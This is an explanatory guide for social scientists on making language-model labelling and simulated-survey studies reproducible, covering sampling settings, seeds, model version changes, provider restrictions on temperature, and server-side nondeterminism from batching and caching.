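# Making language-model experiments in social science reproducible: settings, records, repeated runs, prompt ensembles and deliberating agents

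## Why the same question can get different answers, and what a study needs to hold still

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Social scientists use them mainly in two ways. Some have a model label texts, for example by judging whether a tweet is hostile or whether an article describes a threat, work that research assistants with a codebook used to do. Others have a model stand in for people. The researcher describes a person, say a 45-year-old nurse who votes conservative, and asks the model to answer a questionnaire as that person would. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, call the simulated person a synthetic respondent and the practice silicon sampling. Labelling is more common, according to Abdurahman,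 Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*. Political scientists have found further uses, and *AI and Research Methods* (2026) counts six in all.

In both uses, a researcher who sends the same request twice may get two different answers, and anything computed from those answers may differ too.

The example throughout is an invented study with illustrative figures. A political scientist has 1,000 parliamentary speeches and wants to know whether one party is ruder than the other. She has a model label each speech civil or uncivil, then regresses the label on the speaker's party. She is interested in the party coefficient, the estimated gap in incivility between the parties.

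### From prompt to label

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Here it holds a definition of incivility, one speech, and an instruction to reply with a single word. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. With $s_i$ for the score of token $i$:

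$$P(\text{next token}=i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, describe a language model to social scientists as an enlarged logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression weights a few predictors to choose between two outcomes, while a language model weights thousands of features, which it computes from the text, to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

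Suppose that for one speech the token "civil" scores 2.0, "uncivil" scores 1.6, and every other token scores too low to matter. The formula gives probabilities of about 60 percent and 40 percent. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Call one complete pass of the task, with the model, prompt and settings held fixed, a run. The speech will be labeled civil in about 60 of 100 runs, and two runs will disagree on it about 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). If 100 of the 1,000 speeches are as close as this one and the rest are clear-cut, two runs will differ on about 48 labels, and the party coefficient will shift a little.

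After each pick, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. Small differences have little chance to compound in a one-word reply, but far more when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The label then comes after perhaps several hundred picks, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, so an early choice between two near-synonyms can change the rest of the passage.

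How much a researcher can control depends a good deal on where this computation takes place. To process 1,000 speeches, she would write a script rather than use a chat window. The script can send each prompt over the internet to a company's server and collect the reply through an API (application programming interface). This is convenient and needs no special hardware, but the company runs the machine and can change both the model and the software around it. Alternatively, she can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, store and run on their own computer. The stored file stays the same for as long as she keeps it, though she may have to buy or rent a powerful graphics processor to run it. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomness In Large Language Models* that even then the output can depend on the complete hardware and software setup. Some companies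 also host open-weight models and sell access to them through an API, in which case anyone can inspect the weights but the company still runs the server.

### Where the variation enters

Two answers to the same question can come apart at five layers.

| Layer | What differs between the two answers | Noise or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The outcome of the random draw | Noise, though the researcher can often narrow the draw |
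| Arithmetic on the server | Tiny rounding differences in the scores | Noise |
| Model version | The parameters behind one and the same product name | The provider's choice, unless the researcher fixes the version |
| Prompt wording | The definition, the examples, the order of the options | The researcher's choice |
| Choice of model | Developer, size, training data | The researcher's choice |

The random draw gets most of the attention, but it often has the smallest effect of the five causes. For *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers had a model produce a forecast for each of 6,075 survey responses three times with identical input. About 96 percent of the variance in the forecasts was between different survey responses, and about 4 percent was between repeated calls. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Setting it to 0 tells the model to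 pick the likeliest token every time (greedy decoding), which removes the random draw.

The arithmetic can still vary, because rounding depends on such things as the number of requests a server processes together, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Changing the server can have a large effect. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) compares one open-weight model on two hosting services, using the same prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts matched on 217 of 279 cases. The comparison covers only one model and one pair of services, so it is weak evidence of how much results typically differ.

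A change in the model version is easy to miss because the researcher's script can stay the same. Abdurahman and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2023, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 percent to 51.1 percent between March and June, while the product's name stayed the same. Unlike random noise, such a change can shift many labels in the same direction at once, and repeating a task twenty times in one afternoon will not reveal it.

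Researchers choose the wording of a prompt, though they may not think of it as a decision. Two seemingly equivalent definitions of incivility can lead to different labels on borderline speeches. In simulated surveys, even features that carry no meaning can change the answers. Hou and Wang cite experiments on questions from the American Community Survey in which the order and lettering of the answer options affected the models' responses. When the experimenters randomized the order, many of the models moved towards choosing all options equally often.

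For the last layer, we have data from a case very close to the invented study. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) compares six classifiers on legislators' tweets that human coders had already marked as civil or uncivil. Five were language models with particular prompts, and the sixth was RoBERTa, an older kind of text model that needs training on hand-labelled examples. For 1,332 of the tweets, or 46.1 percent, at least one of the six classifiers gave the wrong label. All six mislabelled only 116 of these. For the other 1,216, whether a tweet got the right label depended on which classifier the researcher picked.

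How a researcher should handle each layer depends on whether it is noise or a choice. She can reduce noise where the settings allow it, and where they do not, she can average over repeated runs, since independent errors partly cancel. A hundred runs of one prompt measure the answers to that prompt very precisely, but they do not show whether another wording would give the same finding. She therefore needs to hold each choice fixed and record it, then change it on purpose to see whether the finding survives. Hou and Wang list many choices that a simulated survey has to fix: the model release, the instructions, the wording of the questions, the labels and order of the options, the language, the settings for picking tokens, the rule for turning replies into data, and the treatment of refusals.

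### Replicability and robustness

Suppose a colleague wants to check the study of the 1,000 speeches. If she uses the same speeches, script and model and gets the same party coefficient, or one within a margin stated in advance, the result is *replicable*. If she keeps the speeches but switches to another reasonable model, version or prompt and finds much the same gap between the parties, the result is *robust*. These are essentially the definitions of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who build on earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling. Token draws and server arithmetic threaten replicability, while wording and the choice of model affect robustness. If the model is updated without notice, the colleague will be testing the study on a different model while believing she is replicating it.

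Other sources define these words differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting them from a new study with new data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera nearly reverse this, using "reproducibility" to mean applying the same model to new data. Political scientists traditionally called both "replication". The Association for Computing Machinery, the main learned society in computing, swapped its own two definitions (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so a badge it issued in early May 2020 and one from that June use the same word for opposite things. It is safest to ignore a paper's label and check what the researchers held constant.

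The older standard for replication in quantitative social science is that rerunning the code on the data should give the same numbers. Ordinary statistical software can meet this standard, even for methods that involve chance, because researchers can fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. They generally cannot guarantee identical results with a commercial model behind an API. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose a different test, which treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible results. The original researcher runs the task several times and reports the centre and spread of the results, and a replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set beforehand. Coqueret and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat model outputs as draws from a distribution. The idea is older than language models. In the National Academies' account,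 two laboratories measuring the same quantity replicate each other to the extent that their averages and spreads are close and their readings could plausibly have come from one distribution.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera defend the proposal by observing that nobody ever held human coders to the standard of exact replication. Two trained assistants using the same codebook will label some speeches differently, and the same assistant will probably label some differently a year later. But exact replication catches every slip, down to a missing row in the data file, whereas the distributional test allows a margin for noise that can also hide small errors. There is still a good case for asking for identical output when a researcher has stored an open-weight model and can rebuild the whole setup around it. For studies that rely on a company's API, the distributional test is probably the strictest one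 that anybody can pass.

Differences between runs can be small. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had the open-weight model Gemma 4 classify political advertisements, it obtained F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in different runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases in a category and raises few false alarms. These scores differ by at most 0.002, but they are all mediocre.

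### Stable answers and correct ones

A labeller that labels every speech civil would return the same 1,000 labels on every run and on any computer, so it would pass the strictest test of replicability. If expert coders would call 800 of the speeches civil, it would also be right 80 percent of the time. But it would be useless for comparing the parties, because the estimated gap between them would be zero whatever the true gap.

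The National Academies illustrate the difference between precision and accuracy with arrows on a target. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. Repeated runs show how closely a model's answers agree with each other, but a researcher needs an outside standard to judge whether they are accurate. For labelling tasks, that standard is gold labels, the judgements of expert human coders on at least a sample of the texts. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest, for instance, having people code 100 responses out of 1,000 and letting the model code the rest only if it agrees well enough with the human coders on those 100.

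Real classifiers fail less crudely than the invented one, so their errors are harder to notice. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, used a simple program to guess the sex of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers of 1920 from their names. The program guesses without any random draw, so rerunning it gives the same results. It was right 81 percent of the time, but it misclassified about a third of the women as men. Largely because of this, the estimated wage gap between men and women was 0.713 log points, compared with 0.822 in the true records.

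The damage was greater with the legislators' tweets. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera regressed incivility on party, much as in the invented study, using the human labels and then the labels from each of ten combinations of language model and prompt. Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats according to the human labels, but more uncivil according to all ten sets of model labels, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. The models agreed on the wrong direction, and only comparison with the human labels revealed the error. For simulated respondents, the outside standard is a survey of real people, and the same limit applies. Hou and Wang note that more draws measure the model's behaviour more precisely but don't bring it any closer to the human answers.

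## Choosing temperature, top-p and seed

The random draw is the easiest source of variation to adjust, if the model still has settings for it. Temperature and top-p change the probabilities from which the software draws a token, and the seed fixes the random numbers it uses for the draw. The right settings depend on whether the researcher wants one best label for a speech or a spread of answers from a simulated population.

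### Temperature

Temperature, written $T$, is a number that divides every score before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary formula for next-token probabilities. Suppose the political scientist adds a third label, "unclear", to her codebook, and for one speech the model computes a score of 2 for "civil", 1 for "uncivil" and 0 for "unclear" (illustrative numbers, like all those for her study). At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before exponentiation, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

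| Temperature | Civil (score 2) | Uncivil (score 1) | Unclear (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Temperature changes the odds of the labels but not their ranking. "Civil" is 7.4 times as likely as "uncivil" at a temperature of 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. The three probabilities approach one third each as the temperature rises further, and the leading label's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding instead.

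Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 does little to make results more stable on close calls. For the earlier speech with scores of 2.0 and 1.6, two runs disagree 48 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 43 percent of the time at 0.5. The rate falls to 21 percent at 0.2 and about 4 percent at 0.1.

### Top-p

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, adds up their probabilities until the sum reaches p, and discards the rest. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "civil" (0.67) and "uncivil" together reach 0.91, so the software drops "unclear". It then rescales the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1, giving 0.73 for "civil" and 0.27 for "uncivil".

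A low top-p amounts to greedy decoding under another name. At 0.6, "civil" alone reaches the threshold, and the model returns it every time.

If a researcher changes both settings, the result can depend on which one the software applies first. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, software that applies temperature first will keep all three labels, because "civil" and "uncivil" then have a combined probability of only 0.81. Software that applies top-p first will drop "unclear", leaving "civil" with a probability of 0.62 and "uncivil" with 0.38 after the temperature is applied. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* appears to describe applying top-p first. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, accept only one of the two settings at a time, according to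 AWS's *Request and Response*. For labelling, it is simplest to leave top-p at 1 and report the temperature.

### What a seed fixes

A random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. The software can pick a label by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and checking where a random number falls. At temperature 1, "civil" covers 0 to 0.67, "uncivil" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "unclear" covers the rest. If the random number is 0.75, the speech is labeled "uncivil". The same seed will produce 0.75 again on the next run, so the label will again be "uncivil".

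The seed does not affect where the boundaries lie. At a temperature of 0.5, the range for "civil" extends to 0.87, so the same random number, 0.75, now produces "civil". A new model version or a reworded prompt also moves the boundaries. So does a tiny rounding difference on the server, but this matters only when the random number falls very close to a boundary. Providers therefore promise little. Google Cloud describes the seed as a "best effort" and warns that changing the model or temperature can change the response even with the same seed. OpenAI uses the same phrase, does not guarantee determinism, and has deprecated the setting, meaning that it advises against further use and may remove it. At temperature 0 the model does not draw a random number, so the seed has no effect.

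Using the same seed for every run is a mistake when the aim is to measure how much a model's answers vary. If the seed works as intended, twenty runs of the same task will all return the same answer, and the answers will appear not to vary. Each run needs its own seed, which the researcher chooses in advance and records.

Reusing one seed across separate requests can cause an error that is hard to spot. If a script sends 1,000 speeches this way, the random number generator may restart for each one. If the first number is 0.75 every time, then all 100 of the speeches to which the model assigns a 60 percent probability of "civil" and 40 percent of "uncivil" are labeled "uncivil". Separate draws would give about 40 of them that label. The noise no longer cancels across speeches, because it pushes all of them in the same direction. Giving each speech its own seed, such as one based on its row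 number, avoids this.

### One best label

For labelling, the usual advice is to set the temperature at or near 0. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, experts would call 60 of those 100 close speeches civil and 40 uncivil. Greedy decoding labels them all civil and gets 60 right. Sampling at temperature 1 gets about 52 right (60 percent of the 60 civil speeches and 40 percent of the 40 uncivil ones). On real tasks, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding did better than sampling on most of those they evaluated.

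Greedy decoding, though, hides how close the model was to choosing another label. A speech with a 51 percent probability of being labelled "civil" and one with a 99 percent probability both get that label in every run, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) note in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that, once other randomness is removed, a model at temperature 0 gets a given test question right either always or never. They tested four open-weight models at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each temperature. Some questions that a model always got wrong at temperature 0 had their best success rate at a higher temperature. But their measure counts a question as solved if any one of several attempts is correct, which is useful when a program can check the attempts. No such check exists for incivility, so a researcher cannot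 pick out the occasional right answer.

Hiding the close calls can also bias the regression. Suppose each party has 500 speeches, and 80 of the 100 close ones belong to the first party. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 32 of the first party's close speeches and 8 of the second's are uncivil, which adds 4.8 percentage points to the gap between the parties. Greedy decoding labels all 100 civil and removes that part of the gap. Sampling would preserve it on average but mislabel more individual speeches.

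Where the model offers them, it is better to use the probabilities themselves. OpenAI's API can return the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with those of up to 20 alternatives. A value of −0.51 for "civil" means a probability of 0.60. The researcher can then take the most likely label for each speech and still know which classifications were close. She can also use the probability of "uncivil" as the outcome in her regression, but only after checking it against gold labels. For example, about 40 percent of the speeches given a 40 percent probability of being uncivil should actually be uncivil.

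This works best when the reply is a single word. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final label depends on that reasoning. Reasoning that supports "uncivil" will nearly always be followed by that label, so the label's probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning in another run would have supported the opposite.

### A population of simulated respondents

When a model simulates survey respondents, the variation among its answers is part of the result. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same description of a 45-year-old nurse 1,000 times and asks a question with three possible answers, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 1, she gets about 670, 240 and 90 of the respective answers. At temperature 0, she gets the same answer all 1,000 times, even though real nurses disagree on the question. A top-p of 0.9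 would also distort the sample by removing the third answer entirely, because the first two already have a combined probability of 0.91.

At temperature 0, varying the descriptions of simulated people produces only some of the variation needed in their answers. If a researcher simulates 1,000 people this way, nurses may still answer differently from farmers, but two people with the same description will never disagree. This removes the variation within groups, so any standard error she computes from the answers will be too small.

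That is a reason to avoid temperature 0, but it doesn't make 1 the right value. At temperature 1 the software draws from the model's own probabilities, which may not match the opinions of real nurses. She can try several temperatures on questions for which she has real survey answers, pick the one whose spread of answers is closest to the survey's, and fix it before she runs the questions she cares about.

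Temperature may also have almost no effect. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had language models play social media users to test whether the models, like people, rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Each simulated user scrolled through five feeds of four tweets, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The researchers used 100 statements, with ten different sets of feeds for each, and ran everything three times with identical input, producing 336,000 ratings. Three small open-weight models were each run at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, while the fourth model, GPT-5-nano, had a fixed temperature of 1.0.

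The main results were nearly the same at both temperatures. The table gives the estimated effect of repetition on the truth rating of a statement that would otherwise score 4.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.269 | +0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.903 | +0.910 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.915 | +0.868 |

Temperature also had no significant effect in a further statistical model fitted to the ratings of the three open-weight models together. A few other estimates changed more. For example, Llama's effect on importance ratings went from −0.102 to +0.078, though neither value differs significantly from zero.

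Bouleimen and colleagues were surprised that the ratings were practically identical across the three repetitions, even at temperature 1.0. The formula suggests how this can happen. If the leading rating scores 7 points above the next one, its probability at temperature 1 is already 99.9 percent, so lowering the temperature can remove very little variation. Training may also contribute, since Song and colleagues observed that alignment, the later training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, can reduce the variance between samples. The feed around a statement accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the ratings, roughly as much as the statement itself. A researcher who wants varied respondents may therefore get more variation by changing what each one has read than by raising the temperature. Only survey data can show whether that variation resembles the variation among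 people.

### When the model writes the analysis

In both of these uses the model returns a label or a rating. Researchers also increasingly have models write the code that analyses the data, where a single token can matter a great deal. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a task suited to a junior analyst. The models had to write a program that combined twelve yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, marked the reappointments, computed a reappointment rate for each department and year, regressed that rate on the number of appointments, and plotted the result. Cui and Alexander tested each model both with one prompt containing all five steps and with five prompts in sequence, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They ran every combination ten times independently, for a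 total of 480 attempts.

GPT-5-mini could run only at its default temperature of 1, so all 80 of its attempts used that setting. In total, there were 180 attempts at 1.0 and 100 at each of the three lower temperatures.

Temperature had no consistent relationship with how often the programs ran to completion. With the single prompt, most models had high completion rates at every temperature. The prompting method made a much larger difference. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with the single prompt but none with the sequence of five prompts, because its code mishandled a file path at the second step each time.

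A temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical results either. Runs with the same model and prompt still produced different regression estimates, and rounding on the server is one likely reason. The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign. Most runs led to the same conclusion as a human analyst's, that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The estimates fell into clusters, and Cui and Alexander trace the differences to data preparation, including how a program sorted the records, how it handled missing department names and whether it left out a file. The instructions did not cover some of these points, so the model had to choose, and a low temperature could not make up for the missing instructions.

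The test used one task and one dataset, and ten runs per combination are too few to detect a modest effect of temperature, since a single failed run changes the completion rate by ten percentage points. Two of the models also did not run in their normal mode. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its built-in reasoning switched off, and Gemini Pro 3 ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

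### Which models still accept these settings

Many of the newest models have no temperature setting. Most of these are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and the companies that run them have been removing users' control over sampling.

Anthropic made this change with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' models through one API, says that Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (a similar cut-off that keeps only the k most likely tokens). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests to Fable 5.2, the company's newest general model, must also leave out all three, as must requests to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

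OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models kept the temperature setting but allowed only the default value of 1. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported getting an error when he sent GPT-5-nano a temperature of 0.1. Others in the thread had gone back to GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning, so that they could set the temperature. The later GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", according to another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, rejects requests that contain a temperature, and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many providers, advises its users to leave it unset.

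Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for that day state that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite will ignore custom values. Future model generations will return an error instead, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's blog about Google's migration guide.

For research, it is much better for an API to reject an unsupported temperature setting than to ignore it silently. Anthropic's own API returns an error if a request to Claude Sonnet 5 sets a non-default temperature, as the support thread *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* notes, so the researcher learns at once that she can't use that setting. If she reaches the same model through OpenRouter, the request succeeds but the setting has no effect, and she may in good faith write "temperature 0" in her methods section when the model did not run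 at that temperature.

This can affect even unchanged scripts. On 8 October 2026 Google announced that its Gemini API now sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A script that requests the older model at temperature 0 still runs, but it gets the newer model, which ignores the temperature setting.

Researchers can quickly check whether the temperature setting has any effect by sending the same prompt twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at the highest value allowed. The prompt needs to have many possible answers, such as a request for the first sentence of a story. If the replies are equally varied in both batches, the setting probably isn't working. A labelling prompt is a poor choice because the labels may be the same at both temperatures even if the setting works.

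The table shows where things stood in early December 2026.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Not supported | No setting |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | One or the other | No setting |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | Default only | Deprecated, best effort, support varies by model |
| GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning effort "none" | As above |
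| GPT-6 Astra | Temperature rejected | As above |
| GPT-4.1 | Accepted | Deprecated, best effort |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Best effort |
| Open-weight models on one's own machine | Accepted | Accepted |

The GPT-5 row will soon be out of date, because OpenAI has announced that it will shut down all three models on 11 December 2026. Google's July notice lists temperature among the deprecated settings, but not seed. If a model offers none of these settings, a researcher can still record that fact and average over repeated runs.

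The last row matters most for anyone who needs full control. A researcher who runs a model on her own machine also runs the program that draws each token, so no company can take the settings away. This holds for reasoning models too. Orly and colleagues could freely vary the temperature of GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for download and one of the four models in their experiments. Providers of hosted models therefore restrict the settings by choice, since nothing about reasoning models makes the restriction technically necessary.

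### Reasoning effort is a different setting

Many models now offer a reasoning effort setting in place of temperature. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic has five. Google has a comparable setting called thinking level, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) explains that it controls the maximum depth of the model's reasoning. Effort governs how much working the model writes before it answers, so low effort is not a substitute for low temperature. OpenAI's *Model guidance* presents the choice of level as a trade-off between quality, speed and cost. At any level, the software still picks each token by a random draw that the researcher cannot see or change.

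Reasoning effort may still affect how much the answers vary, but the direction is hard to predict. Longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge, but it may also lead both to the same label by different routes. The researcher can test this by labelling a sample of her speeches repeatedly at two levels of effort.

A researcher should set the effort level herself, because the defaults change. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't mention effort ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5. Even at the same level, Opus 5.5 tends to write more reasoning per turn than Opus 5 did. She should therefore treat effort like the prompt and the model, holding it fixed and then varying it on purpose.

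On a model like GPT-5.2, a researcher can't use reasoning and set the temperature at the same time. The political scientist can switch reasoning off and label her speeches at temperature 0, or leave it on and accept the company's sampling settings. She can test both options on the speeches that her expert coders have labelled. If the model is about as accurate without reasoning, she loses little by switching it off to control the temperature.

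## Why identical settings still give different output, and how to prevent it

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, but a server may still return different text for the same prompt because the arithmetic that produces the token scores can vary slightly between runs. This variation is usually too small to change a one-word label, but it can lead to completely different text in a long answer.

### Rounding and the order of addition

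A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 correctly gives 1, while 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0. The exact value of −10^20 + 1 needs 20 digits, but the standard format keeps about 16, so rounding removes the 1 before the two large numbers cancel.

Language models often use much less precise numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, so 1.00012 becomes 1. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps about three, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Computing a single score takes many steps, each of which adds thousands of products, and every addition can introduce a rounding error.

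The order of these additions depends on how many requests the server processes together. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work in parallel, and small programs called kernels divide each operation among them. To save time, the server groups requests from different users into a batch. A large batch gives every core its own sums to compute. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then add the partial results.

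Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single core working from left to right gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, and does the same with each remaining 0.4, so it ends with 100. If two cores share the work, the first rounds 100.4 to 100, the second gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Many fast kernels lack this property, as Horace He pointed out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same result each time, which counts against the common explanation that output varies because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The result for a single row did change when he computed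 it alone instead of together with 2,047 others. The server's arithmetic is therefore repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but users cannot see the batch, which depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding difference changes the text at temperature 0 only if it changes which token is most probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent, so greedy decoding picked a different word in each run.

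Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They ran ten test questions through four open-weight models, each time in a batch with randomly chosen other questions, and repeated this 50 times for each configuration. They used four types of GPU and batches of 2 to 16 prompts. For about 90 percent of the candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percent across the 50 runs. Almost all the large variations were in tokens with a probability between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

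The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this pattern. With only two candidates, the probability of the first depends on the gap $d$ between their scores, and a small change in the gap has a predictable effect:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta d$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 at 0.99. The same error in the scores therefore changes a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as much as a probability of 0.99. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores vary by similar amounts at all probabilities.

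A single changed token can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 350 requests one at a time, then sent the same requests at six per second so that the server processed them in batches. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some replies matched for all 512. But after the first difference, the two versions usually had almost no further passages in common.

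The best-known demonstration is in the post by Thinking Machines Lab, which asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. There were 80 different replies, and the most frequent one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same.

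Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences affect the correctness of the answers. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature 0 in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

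| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The reasoning models vary more because they write far more tokens before they answer and their top candidates for the next token are often nearly tied. The 9-point figure is also partly due to the small test, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though more than 90 percent of its replies differed somewhere between set-ups.

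The effect is smaller for short problems. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent.

The evidence conflicts on which batch sizes are safe. Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. The two studies also measured variation differently. Fu and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups, each with two or four GPUs.

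### Caching

Servers usually store intermediate results for text they have recently processed and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching. The invented study is a typical case, since all 1,000 prompts begin with the same definition of incivility. Reuse saves a lot of time, but it also changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

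*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect. The researchers sent requests one at a time, so that no two shared a batch, and used temperature 0 and a fixed seed. In each of 80 tasks, a model used software tools over about ten successive requests. They tested ten configurations on llama.cpp and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models on one's own machine. With caching off, a second pass reproduced all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities exactly.

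Switching caching on changed the course of 36 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the configuration. Two passes with caching on also differed in 9 to 78 percent of the tasks, because the server still held results from earlier requests and these affected its answers. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each pass, the answers with caching on also repeated exactly.

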